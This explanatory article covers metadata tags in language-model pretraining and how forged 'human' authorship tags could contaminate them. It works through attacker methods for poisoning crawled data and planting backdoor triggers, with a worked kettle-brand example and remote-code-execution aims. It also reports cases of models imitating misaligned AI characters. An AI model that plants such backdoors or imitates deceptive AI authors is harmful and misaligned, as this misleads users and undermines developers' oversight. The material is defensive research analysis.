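# Forged authorship tags in language-model training data

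## What is an authorship tag, and what does it mean to forge one?

An authorship tag is a label that a developer attaches to a training document to record whether a human or a machine wrote it, or which author or site it came from. The document is part of the training data for a language model, a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. Developers train these models on an enormous quantity of writing, most of it from the public web and some of it now produced by other language models. Some proposals would tag the whole training corpus so that a user could later ask the finished model for only the human kind of text. This works only to the extent that the tags are true. Some tags will be false by accident, but a tag is forged when somebody deliberately causes it to be false.

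### How a tag steers a model

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The developer takes documents from a crawl such as Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, cuts them into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the model to give a higher probability to each token, given all the tokens before it. The product of those probabilities is the probability of the whole document, and pretraining raises its logarithm across the corpus, so the model learns to imitate the corpus. The model gets no information about where a document came from beyond what the text itself reveals, so a joke about Apple's Tim Cook and a biography of him are treated the same way. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and proposes restoring the source information.

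Their method is a form of metadata conditioning: the developer places a label in front of each document and trains the model to predict the text given the label. For a label M and document tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the training loss is

loss = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | M, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Ordinary pretraining teaches the model P(text). When the training text is tagged, the model learns P(text | tag), and a user who starts a prompt with a tag gets the kind of text that carried that tag in training.

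The paper's version, MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown), uses the domain name of the site where the crawler found the page as the label. For the first 90% of training, a line with "URL:" and the domain name precedes every document. Gao and colleagues compute the loss only on the document, because early trials suggested that training on the label's tokens was slightly harmful. For the last 10%, the cooldown, they train on documents without labels.

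Without the cooldown, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with labels averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests when tested without them, compared with 55.7 for a model that had never seen labels. With the cooldown, the average rose to 56.7. MeCo needed 160 billion tokens to reach the score that a model trained without labels reached with 240 billion, or 33% fewer. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost. They argue that the variance is low, but differences of a few tenths of a point may not be meaningful.

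The labels still affect the model's output after the cooldown. When Gao and colleagues put the address of Fact Monster, a real trivia site, before each question, the model answered 60.9% of CommonsenseQA (a test of everyday knowledge) correctly, compared with 53.6% with the address of a 4chan board and 54.7% with no address. Invented addresses, one to suit each test, also raised the average across ten tests from 56.7 to 57.2, but did almost nothing for the model trained without labels. Wikipedia's address made the model's free-running output several times less toxic than an ordinary model's.

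One variant of the experiment replaced every domain name with a random string, and the average test score stayed at 56.7. So the efficiency gain doesn't require a meaningful label, only one that groups documents that belong together. If steering works the same way (this is an inference, since the comparison measured test scores), a tag containing the word "human" will come to stand for whatever the documents under it have in common, whether or not humans wrote them. Anyone who can get documents under the tag can then shift its meaning.

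Developers have since used the technique in much larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a 196-billion-parameter model whose developers put a readable line before each training example, giving its content type, language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, they trained the model to predict this line as well as the text after it. After that, they kept the line as context but excluded it from the loss.

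### Earlier tags for quality and for machine-made text

One important forerunner of MeCo labelled text by quality. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran an automatic scorer over every sentence or line of the training data and put a control token, "good" or "bad", in front of it, depending on whether its score reached a threshold. The models were small, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion training tokens. In one of three tasks, the scorer was a classifier of toxic comments. Text the model produced after the "good" token had a mean toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained in the ordinary way. The bad text stayed in the training set, so the model still learned from it, but it also learned to distinguish it from the good text.

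The same classifier set the training labels and graded the output, so the measurement can't detect false tags caused by the classifier's own mistakes. If the classifier misses a toxic sentence, that sentence gets the "good" token in training and counts as clean if the model produces it.

Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), also conjectures that text without control tokens is unfamiliar to such a model, the problem that MeCo's cooldown addresses. Quality labels are still used in safety research. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning token at scattered points in text that a scorer rates unsafe, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies when in training such measures begin. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure drops any continuation that makes the warning token likely.

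Machine translation researchers had earlier used something closer to an authorship tag than a quality score is. Translation systems learn from pairs of sentences, and since genuine pairs are scarce, developers make more by back-translation. To train an English-to-German system, for example, they translate real German text into English by machine and train the system on the resulting pairs. Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, put a reserved token before each machine-made English sentence. In their English-to-German comparison, the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 33.12 without the token and 34.83 with it. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), on a much larger translation system, used separate tokens for different kinds of secondary data and found signs that this finer distinction helps further.

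The closest precedent for a "human" tag is probably in *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (Riley, Caswell and colleagues, 2019). Translated text has recognisable features, which linguists call translationese, but most training sets do not record which side of a pair is the original. Riley and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict this, using machine translations as a stand-in for human ones, and tagged 41 million English–French pairs with its predictions. When they used the tag to request "original" French, raters preferred the tagged system's fluency in 31.9% of comparisons and an untagged system's in 26.6%. They also scored its accuracy at 4.72, against 4.51 for the untagged system, on a six-point scale. The raters agreed with one another rather poorly, and an English–German version brought no gain in BLEU. Still, the tag steered the French output even though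 the classifier's F1 score was only 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

A model can come to depend on its tags, and this is easiest to see in an artificial setting. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated strings from 32 small grammars and put labels identifying the grammar in front of half the training examples. Training with labels cut prediction error substantially when the labels were present at test time and made no difference on average when they were absent. It did hurt performance on very short prompts. Given five tokens of text, a model trained without labels produced a grammatical string in 81% of trials, while a model trained with full labels never did. Given 25 tokens, the two performed equally well. The second model seems to have relied on the label to identify the grammar and learned less well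 to infer it from a few symbols.

Caswell and colleagues found something similar in their translation model, which put heavy attention on the tag whenever there was one. A model that depends on its tags this way will presumably make less use of the text to correct a false tag, though neither experiment included false tags.

### Three ways to a false tag

A mislabeled document is one whose tag is false for any reason, including honest error. For example, Riley and colleagues' classifier mislabeled many sentences, and they treated crawled news as original text because they assumed most of it was.

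A false tag can also start as a false claim on the page. If someone puts "by Jane Miller, staff writer" above a machine-generated article, a pipeline that reads bylines turns the claim into a tag. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes roughly this sort of pipeline for Grover, a model that writes news articles from fields for domain, date, authors and headline. The pipeline used a software library to extract text and metadata from Common Crawl pages on 5,000 news domains. A publisher who invents a byline indirectly sets the authors field in such a pipeline. A page might also contain a line that copies the format of the developer's own labels. MeCo's label is ordinary text, so the format alone does not prevent this, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

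The third case is harder to spot because the attacker never writes the tag. Developers compute many tags from the text itself. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tagged documents with topics and quality scores. A language model assigned the topics, and a regression model trained on another language model's grades for 410,000 web samples assigned the scores. Such tags can make training more efficient. With the fine-grained quality scores, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them.

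A detector, a program that estimates from the text alone whether a machine wrote it, could produce an authorship tag in the same way. An attacker who knows or guesses how the detector works can then rework a machine-written page until the detector classifies it as human-written. The page doesn't need to make any claim about its author. Because the developer's own software attaches the false tag while working as designed, an audit that looks for tampering with the labels will find none.

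MeCo takes its site tags from the domain name in the crawl record, so an attacker cannot get a page hosted elsewhere tagged as Wikipedia by writing "Wikipedia" on it. If they get a paragraph of machine text into Wikipedia itself, the site tag is true. The pipeline produces a false authorship tag only if the developer has a rule that everything from Wikipedia counts as "human".

### What the model learns from false tags

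Let the false-human share, ε, be the fraction of documents tagged "human" that a machine wrote. A model that fits its training data perfectly learns

P(text | "human") = (1−ε)·P_human + ε·P_machine

where P_human and P_machine are the distributions of the human-written and machine-written documents under that tag. The formula is just the rule for averaging over two groups. Draw a document at random from the "human" pile: with probability 1−ε a person wrote it, and with probability ε a machine did. A model that imitates the pile will do the same, so a bare request for human text returns machine text at the rate ε. This is a derivation. The experiments with MeCo, with quality tokens and with translation tags did not include forged tags, so its consequences for forgery are predictions.

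Under honest error, P_machine is whatever machine text the pipeline happened to misjudge. A forger chooses the text, and so controls the distribution of the forged part of ε. A long forgery also carries more weight than a short one, because ε counts documents but pipelines cut long documents into several training sequences (Fan and colleagues attach the tag to each).

A prompt changes the proportions much more drastically. Suppose the user supplies the tag and an opening passage q. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the machine-written part in what follows is

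ε·P_machine(q) / [(1−ε)·P_human(q) + ε·P_machine(q)]

Suppose ε = 1%, and a particular subject opens one in a million human documents but one in a thousand machine documents. The machine part of the mixture then has a weight of about 91% on that subject. A low overall error rate can therefore hide subjects on which the "human" tag yields mostly machine text, and an attacker can search for them. Where people have written nothing, as with requests for superhuman work, the human part of the mixture contributes nothing.

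### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A poisoned document is one that somebody plants in training data to change the model's behaviour. Poisoned documents can teach a model a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular input feature is present. The feature is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload.

Suppose someone publishes pages on kitchen equipment in which the nonsense word "velquorn" always comes just before a recommendation of Brand X kettles. If the attack works, a model trained on those pages answers ordinary questions about kettles normally but recommends Brand X when the question contains "velquorn". The word is the trigger and the recommendation is the payload. A developer who tests the model only with ordinary questions will see nothing wrong.

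Experimenters plant backdoors in much this way. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes a baseline that inserts a trigger token at a random place in the input half of some training examples, puts a fixed sequence at the start of the output half, and leaves the rest of training unchanged. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger instead of a word, and its attack succeeded almost every time once poisoned samples made up about 5% of the training data. An authorship tag is also an input feature, and *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) is about metadata that controls a model even when the metadata is correct.

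### The attacker's aims and reach

One reason to forge a tag is to spread a claim. A model trained on machine-written propaganda tagged "human" can repeat it when a user asks what people write on the subject. In 2019, Zellers and colleagues found some evidence that machine writing can make a claim more credible. Raters scored human-written propaganda 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and 2.42 after the language model Grover rewrote it. The raters were human, so the study doesn't show what a model absorbs from its training data.

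Other attackers want a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) studies ways to plant one in AI agents through pretraining data. One of its attacks aims at remote code execution, where the attacker's commands run on somebody else's machine. Many forgers, though, will have no interest in the model. They sell machine text and want it to pass as human with readers, clients or search engines. The false tag is a by-product, but it still raises ε.

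The attacker is an outsider who can publish on the web but has no access to the developer's systems. (An insider could edit the labels directly, which is an access-control problem.) The attacker chooses a page's text, subject, length, style, byline and stated date, as well as where to host it and how many similar pages to make. If the developer has published the tagging program, the attacker can also test pages on it before posting them.

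An attacker cannot change the tag or the crawler's record of where and when it found the page. The developer decides how often and at what stage the page appears in training, and what later training does to its effects. The page may not get into the training data at all. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes a pipeline that screens out pages written for search engines, uses the combined output of six scorers to discard the lower quality tiers, removes duplicates, and thins out overly large clusters of similar pages. A few well-written forgeries on different subjects would probably have a better chance of getting through than a thousand near-identical ones.

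## What does a forged "human" tag do when the model is asked for superhuman work?

Some people want a "human" tag so that a model can do better work than anyone has yet done while still imitating people. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) examine this idea in detail in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a language model as a predictor that takes observations and produces the text most likely to follow. Their running example is research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. A user would give the predictor evidence that human researchers had made great progress, and it would write what those researchers would have written. Their case is almost entirely theoretical, with a few trials on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models but no experiments on tagged training data.

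A human may not be the most likely author of very good text. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 the players would almost certainly have been human, but by 2022 at least one would almost certainly have been a computer. A good predictor continuing the record of such a game will therefore imitate a chess engine. The same happens in other fields as AI systems get better at them, and the growing quantity of machine text on the web makes a machine author more likely still.

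Imitating a chess engine is harmless, but a user might instead ask for a full solution to the alignment problem, published a year from now. Human researchers are very unlikely to produce one in that time. It's also unlikely that a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers did not intend) will write a false solution to manipulate its readers. If that is still more likely than humans solving the problem, the best prediction is whatever such an AI would write. The result could be bad advice even if the training data contains no text by a misaligned AI and the model is not very capable. A human researcher's best imitation of a malign superintelligence would also be a bad source of advice.

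In one trial, a GPT-3.5 model wrote a bland article about the future of AI and ended it by saying the author was an AI writer. When the question of authorship came at the start of the article, the model gave a different answer, so it may have inferred the author from its own prose. This is only one example, and Hubinger and colleagues note that fine-tuning may have biased the model towards calling itself an AI.

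### Labels for date and address

Hubinger and colleagues suggest labeling every training document with its date and web address. A prompt could then include a label naming a reliable site and a future date, and the model would be less likely to produce a present-day page that claims to be from the future. They would put the label at random points in the text, so that a user could also start a label halfway through a document and see how the model completes it. These labels don't state whether a human or a machine wrote the text, but an authorship tag would be added to the training data in the same way.

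A label can be faked, so a model that has learned to expect some mislabeling remains uncertain about a text's source even when the prompt labels it. The GPT-3.5 trials hint at this. One model often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they carried a date after 2022, but accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic, and the same article could fail with the date 2050 and pass with 2100.

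They advise developers to commit in advance to keeping all training metadata as genuine as they can, and to make this as obvious to the model as possible. False labels in prompts should do no harm as long as none appear in training, because the model should learn only how the training data came about. The commitment helps restrain a developer who might be tempted to falsify labels, but it does much less against forgers, since a developer can't promise on their behalf.

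### The camera that never shows machine text

A language model learns about the world only through its training data. Hubinger and colleagues call the process that produces this data a "camera". The camera includes what people put on the web, what the crawler collects, what the filters remove and how software splits the rest into tokens. To predict the data well, a model has to represent the camera as well as the world.

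This suggests that removing all machine-written text from the training data could also keep the model imitating people. The remaining documents would still often mention AI systems, but the model might learn that its training data never includes AI output, and apply the rule "never predict AI text" even when a prompt calls for very good work. In a tagged corpus, the equivalent rule is that the "human" tag never appears above machine-written text.

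Under an absolute rule of "never predict AI text", no amount of quality could make a machine author likely. But the rule would fail if any machine text leaked into the training data. The training loss is a negative log-probability, so giving machine text a probability of zero would make the loss infinite on the first machine document that got through. A rule of "rarely predict AI text" would fit the data.

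That point is about logic more than training, because real models don't assign probabilities of exactly zero, and one document in a billion hardly changes their weights. The leak also has to be recognisable. A chatbot's stock apology on a page tagged "human" is plain evidence against the rule, but a forgery that nothing in the data distinguishes from human writing is not. Clumsy forgeries may therefore do more damage here than good ones, though nobody seems to have tested this.

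Hubinger and colleagues have two further doubts about the plan. Nobody understands how models generalise from the way their data was collected, so a model trained on perfectly clean data might still not learn the intended rule. A malign superintelligence could also manipulate people into writing what it wants, in which case even text correctly tagged as human would in effect be the AI's.

### How quality multiplies a small error

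Assume for now that the rule has failed and that the model has learned the mixture of human and machine text under the "human" tag. Before the prompt mentions quality, the odds of a machine author are ε to 1−ε, where ε is the false-human share. If the machine documents under the tag reach the requested quality R times as often as the human ones, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by R:

P(machine | "human" tag, quality) = εR / (εR + 1 − ε)

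The table gives the result for some illustrative values. Nobody has measured R for authorship-tagged text.

| False-human share (ε) | R = 1 | R = 100 | R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

When R is 10,000, a corpus whose "human" tags are 99.9% correct returns mostly machine text. Human and machine text are equally likely when ε is about 1/R, so each tenfold rise in R requires one-tenth as many false tags to keep them equal.

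Repeated use makes the requirement stricter. Hubinger and colleagues consider splitting a research problem into many parts and running each separately. If each run independently has probability p of imitating a deceptive AI, we should expect about one such run in every 1/p attempts. Likewise, a 1% chance of machine text produces about one machine answer in a hundred. Putting one answer into the next prompt would be worse, because a year's worth of research is even less likely to be human work if it appears overnight than if it appears after a year.

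### Does a model learn the mixture?

The formula's result depends on how good the forged pages are. Most forgers sell ordinary text, and their pages may reach a very high standard no more often than human pages do. In that case R is about 1 in the training data, and the forgeries have little effect. If the user asks for something better than any document in the corpus, the data provide no value for R, and the model has to extrapolate from what it has learned elsewhere about the relative abilities of people and machines.

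A prompt that requests quality also differs from one that contains it. A page titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" might be a joke or the work of a crank, and humans write plenty of both. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 that title, it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the page as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote what purported to be a real attempt. A bare claim of brilliance therefore probably has an R close to 1. The first half of a brilliant proof would have a much higher R, and the model's own answer might too as it gets longer.

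A trained network may also give the tag more weight than Bayes' rule does, as the label-dependent models of Higuchi and colleagues suggest. It might then keep imitating humans even when the quality of the text suggested that a machine wrote it. A forged tag would then do less harm to the model's responses to requests for superhuman work, but would be more likely to make the model treat the forged text as human.

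Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) ran the closest direct test of whether models learn how far to trust a label, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about famous people, with the names replaced by invented aliases. Other training examples defined the aliases, and each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions after the first string always agreed with the answers in the data, and definitions after the second never did. They then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions, and tested what it had learned. It relied more on the new definitions that followed the reliable string. The difference was small but statistically significant across 20 runs.

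When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the strings less reliable, the gap narrowed. This fits the warning that mislabeling weakens metadata. But when a string nearly always preceded true definitions, the model absorbed the few false ones after it more than the true ones after the unreliable string. If authorship tags behave similarly, cleaning up a corpus leaves fewer forgeries but gives each one more influence on the model.

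Those strings marked whether a statement was true, not who wrote it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found an exception they could not explain. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions that followed a string it had never seen than with those that followed the reliable string.

### Which machine does the model imitate?

A machine author isn't necessarily misaligned. If the chance of a machine author is 91% and one in a hundred of the possible machine authors is misaligned, the model has about a 0.9% chance of imitating a misaligned one. A forger's sales copy, written by an ordinary chatbot, does little to raise the misaligned share of machine authors. It teaches the model that machines sometimes write under the "human" tag, but the model has to learn from other documents what a very capable machine would write.

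Stories and articles about AI are one such source. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the material about AI systems. They gave each model thousands of short scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The model trained on ordinary web data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs, at about 1% of the training tokens, raised this to 51%. Adding the same quantity of documents about well-behaved AIs instead reduced it to 9%, and filtering out most discussion of AI reduced it to 31%.

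On scenarios from sources that the synthetic documents did not cover, stories about misbehaving AIs made no difference, and the misalignment rate was 40% with or without them. Stories about well-behaved AIs still reduced it to 6%. The harmful effect also disappeared after the usual fine-tuning for a chat assistant, when the model trained on stories of misbehaviour was misaligned less often than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text per model, so an outsider who wanted to make the AI character that a model imitates more malign would need to publish an enormous amount of text for a modest and perhaps temporary effect. They trained each model only once, and none of the documents carried authorship tags. The prompts also told the model that it was an AI assistant, so the experiment can't show how often a "human" tag would lead the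 model to imitate an AI character.

A case involving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is closer to the problem of missing or false labels. The model's pretraining data included about 150,000 transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a model had played a misaligned AI in a fictional setting, but the system prompts that explained the fiction were missing. An early version of Opus 4 then reproduced parts of the scenario as if they were true. When it replied to a greeting, its reasoning included a reminder to protect the interests of a fictional chicken company. This happened most often when the prompt contained the transcripts' distinctive tag for private reasoning or when the subject was animal welfare.

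Anthropic largely fixed the problem with additional training, and after some small experiments considered it very unlikely that the transcripts had affected the model's behaviour more broadly. So a production model learned to imitate a particular AI character from a large batch of documents without their context, but the effect was fairly narrow. The transcripts were not forged or tagged as human.

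*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops the general idea, crediting Hubinger and colleagues among others. On their account, a model learns many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about keeping a secret goal, the model continued it with the goal of making paperclips. That goal is a cliché of stories about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that the later training had encouraged it.

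A model trained to insert security flaws into code can become malicious in unrelated conversations. This doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for flawed code, because the same code is then evidence of following instructions. A correct "machine" tag might help in a similar way by attributing a manipulative document to a machine, whereas a forged "human" tag would attribute it to people and so change how the model imitates them. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments changed the instructions and not the stated author.

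All of this assumes that the finished model still works as a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether it does after fine-tuning with human feedback, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. Ordinary chat training also teaches the model that it is an AI, which works against a request to imitate humans. Hubinger and colleagues also list as open questions how training with metadata tags changes a model's behaviour and whether developers can train a model to predict humans instead of AIs without making it less capable.

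### More evidence in the prompt, and the floor

A user who doubts the tag can add other evidence to the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues suggest showing the same document online on several days, along with news reports from reliable outlets, technical reviews and cryptographically signed statements from researchers. They propose this mainly to rule out fiction and parody, but it can also help against forged tags. Evidence that accompanies human documents a thousand times as often as forged ones divides the odds of a machine author by a thousand. In the example with ε at 0.1% and R at 10,000, this lowers the probability from 91% to about 1%. Evidence that a forger can easily copy, such as a byline, has almost no effect.

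Evidence about the state of the world might help too. The prompt could describe a disaster that destroyed the factories where AI chips are made, so that a powerful new AI became less likely. But there is a limit, which Hubinger and colleagues call a floor. The model assigns some probability, a, to the possibility that a malign superintelligence already exists. Suppose that such an AI could fake any observation, and that it knows which observations the user will put in the prompt. It can then arrange for all of them to appear, so the prompt is nearly certain if the AI exists. If h is the probability that the same observations come about without it, then

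P(malign AI | prompt) = a / (a + (1 − a)h)

If a is one in 10,000 and h is one in 1,000, again only for illustration, the probability that the malign AI is behind the prompt is about 9%. If the user adds a reassuring detail that would occur in only one in 1,000 of the human cases, h falls to one in a million and the probability rises to 99%. Once h is below a, the malign AI is the likelier explanation, and further evidence of the kind it can fake makes it likelier still.

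This floor would exist even in a corpus with no false tags, because it depends on what the model predicts about the world and not on ε. Its height depends heavily on the assumption that an AI can fake anything, though. If the AI could produce the observations in the prompt only one time in a hundred, the floor would be a hundred times lower. The user also cannot observe a directly. Hubinger and colleagues note that a capable model might consider a nuclear war, for example, much less likely than the user does, so that a prompt about one would fall below the floor without the user knowing.

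Their last suggestion is to ask for less ambitious work. For work that people commonly produce, R is close to 1 and the chance of machine text is not much more than ε. Even at R = 10, a false-human share of 0.1% gives only about a 1% chance. A user can write a series of prompts describing less and less likely achievements, measure the quality of the answers, and stop when it no longer improves, since a more ambitious prompt would increase the risk without improving the answers. This means giving up on work that no conceivable group of people could produce, because the model would almost certainly predict an AI author for it.

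## How many honest labeling errors can tagged training tolerate?

Nobody seems to have measured how many errors training can tolerate in human and machine tags. The evidence comes from arithmetic, experiments with other kinds of label, and a study of image generators in which researchers deliberately corrupted the labels. It suggests that a developer can tolerate a fair number of human documents tagged "machine" but far fewer machine documents tagged "human", especially if those are concentrated in one subject or language.

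### Errors at random

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, 700 by people and 300 by machines, and the labeling program mislabels a random 5% of each. The "human" pile then contains 665 human documents and 15 machine ones, so the false-human share, ε, is 2.2%. The "machine" pile contains 285 machine documents and 35 human ones, so 10.9% of it is mislabeled. These shares depend on the mix of the corpus as well as on the program. If machines wrote 90% of the documents, the same program would produce a "human" pile that is 32% machine text. A labeler that works well enough today could therefore fail on a later crawl with more machine text, even if its error rate stays the same.

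A classifier can often ignore random errors in its training labels, because it only has to pick the more likely answer. A language model has to reproduce the whole distribution, including the errors. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on strings from artificial grammars and put mistakes into a fraction γ of them. Given no opening text, the models produced faulty strings with probability γ. They continued a correct opening correctly, and they always made mistakes after a faulty one. The strings had no tags, but the result shows that a model can produce bad text in proportion to its share of the data. It also suggests that ε matters most at the start of a document, before the text itself shows what kind it is.

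Sampling at a low temperature, which favours the likeliest next token, gave mostly correct strings even when every training string was corrupted. It probably won't help with mislabeled documents. It removes grammar mistakes because they are unlikely tokens in otherwise regular strings, but a fluent machine-written article may contain no unlikely tokens to remove.

Random errors also weaken the tag. Let δ be the fraction of "machine" documents that a person wrote. Then for a model that fits its data perfectly,

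P(text | "human") − P(text | "machine") = (1 − ε − δ)·(P_human − P_machine)

In the 1,000-document example, the tags preserve 87% of the true difference between human and machine text. If the error rates ε and δ add up to 1, the tag has no effect.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Steerable by Design* that a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit without labels has to infer the source from the text so far, so a few Reddit-like sentences can lead it to imitate Reddit. A model given a reliable source label doesn't need to infer the source. If some labels are wrong, the model again has to use the text to judge whether the tag is correct. If each machine-like sentence in a prompt is twice as likely to come from a machine as from a person, seven such sentences outweigh the "human" tag at an error rate of ε = 1%. Cutting the error rate a hundredfold, to ε = 0.01%, raises that number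 only to fourteen.

### Errors that cluster

Real labeling programs make more errors on some kinds of text, such as very short posts or languages that were rare in their training data. Suppose a labeler is perfect except in one language, which makes up 1% of the documents tagged "human", and half of the documents in that language are unnoticed machine translations. The overall ε is only 0.5%, but the model can distinguish between languages, so it can learn a separate mixture of human and machine text for each. A user who asks for human text will get it in English, but will get machine text half the time in the affected language. More training data of the same kind only teaches the model this pattern more exactly.

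An audit could easily miss the problem. A random sample of 1,000 documents from the pile would contain about ten in that language and about five errors, which would look like scattered mistakes unless somebody sorted them by language. A limit on ε therefore has to hold within every subject, language and quality level that users will ask for, and a low average error rate across the corpus isn't enough to show that it does.

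Errors that label human text as machine-written can cluster too. If the labeler mistakes formulaic technical prose for machine writing, it tags most human examples of that prose as "machine", and the model learns that people seldom write that way.

### The unequal cost of the two errors

Machine text tagged "human" contaminates the class the user will request. Human text tagged "machine" makes that class smaller, but it stays in the training set, and the model can still learn language and facts from it, much as Korbak's models learned from text under the "bad" token. If the user never requests machine text, scattered errors of the second kind mostly waste data.

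If a machine-written document tagged "human" does C times as much harm as a human-written document tagged "machine", then to minimize expected harm the developer should apply the "human" tag only when the probability of a machine author is below 1/(1 + C). With C = 99, the threshold is 1%.

With only two tags, though, a strict threshold causes every doubtful human document to be tagged "machine", which raises δ and weakens the contrast between the tags again. A third tag, "unknown", can be used for those documents instead. The table applies both schemes to the same 1,000 documents. The three-tag counts are invented to illustrate the tradeoff.

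| Scheme | Tag | Human-written | Machine-written | Share with a false tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tags | "human" | 665 | 15 | 2.2% |
| Two tags | "machine" | 35 | 285 | 10.9% |
| Three tags | "human" | 490 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Three tags | "unknown" | 200 | 49 | none |
| Three tags | "machine" | 10 | 250 | 3.8% |

The strict "human" pile has about a quarter fewer human documents than the looser one, but its share of machine-written documents is less than a tenth as large. As a result, 96% of the difference between the "human" and "machine" tags survives, up from 87%. These gains require a labeler that reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. A machine-written document confidently labeled human goes into the "human" pile under either scheme.

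Researchers have already trained models with something like an "unknown" tag. Higuchi and colleagues replaced the labels with blanks in half of their training examples, and Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, left the label empty for 10% of theirs. Both groups chose the blanks at random, but an "unknown" tag would go to texts whose authorship is hard to establish. The "human" tag would then cover only text that is easy to prove human, perhaps old books and newspapers, and a model asked for human text might produce dated prose. Replacing some well-supported tags with "unknown" at random would keep that tag from meaning only "doubtful", but the "human" tag would still lack the kinds of human writing that are hard to verify.

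### What labels are worth when they are imperfect

A perfectly accurate label can greatly reduce the harm that junk data does to a model's storage of useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on synthetic biographies. One-eighth of the tokens were about people who each appeared 100 times. The rest were junk, about people drawn from a pool so large that most of the pool never appeared. The junk cut the models' capacity for storing the useful facts by up to a factor of 20. When a special token preceded every useful biography, the loss was only a factor of two, and with 300 exposures it disappeared. The models were given no explanation of the token. Allen-Zhu and Li propose using site names such as wikipedia.org in the same way.

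The tagged-training experiments put the token on the right documents every time. With seven parts junk to one part useful text, a labeler that gave the token to all the useful text and 1% of the junk would have made 6.5% of the marked text junk. It is unknown how much of the benefit would remain with that error rate.

Labels from classifiers are closer to what an authorship tagger would produce, and they have had mixed results. Fan and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with three kinds of label: the full web address, a classifier's quality score from 0 to 5, and a topic and format chosen by classifiers from 576 combinations. Only the address sped up training. With five worked examples in each test prompt, it raised the average on nine tests from 46.7 to 47.8, and the model matched ordinary training with 40% fewer tokens. With no examples in the prompt,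 there was hardly any gain. Quality scores alone gave an average of 46.6, and combining them with the address gave 46.1. Fan and colleagues suspect that the two labels group documents in conflicting ways. They also failed to reproduce the benefit of MeCo, the site-name method, though their data, model and test software differed from MeCo's.

The topic and format labels did help to steer output. Fan and colleagues used guidance, which exaggerates a label's influence on each token:

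P(token) ∝ P(token | no label) · [P(token | label) / P(token | no label)]^g

At g = 1 the label has its normal effect, and higher values exaggerate it. At g = 1.5, topic and format labels raised GPT-4o's score for the model's continuations from 8.01 to 9.07 out of 10 on health prompts, and from 5.35 to 7.15 on history prompts. At g = 1, the labels raised the health score to 8.26 and slightly lowered the history score.

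Guidance might therefore restore some of the strength a tag loses to random errors. It acts on single tokens, but if it acted on whole documents, g = 1.5 would reduce the machine share of "human" output in the two-tag example from 2.2% to about 0.5%. Guidance also distorts what the model writes. With a fashion-blog label and g = 2, a model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup". Nor can guidance supply human text on a subject where the "human" pile has none.

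In the later *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues found that how finely a label is graded matters. Quality scores rounded to three levels gave an average of 46.6, no better than ordinary training, while the same scores in finer steps gave 47.3. An authorship tag with only two or three values is similarly coarse, so it probably won't make training faster, but it would be useful for steering the model.

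In the same experiments, adding the same five new, uninformative tokens to documents still raised the average to 47.1. The model's attention to these tokens varied with document quality, so it had begun to sort documents by quality without being given a score. A model might likewise learn the "human" documents that resemble machine text as a separate group, which is what the mixture formula assumes.

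Accurate labels have a cost too, as the failure of Higuchi and colleagues' fully labeled model on very short prompts showed. A simple classifier reading that model's internal activations could guess the grammar from five tokens only at about the rate of chance. They explain this by splitting the prediction in two:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(continuation | prompt, label) · P(label | prompt)

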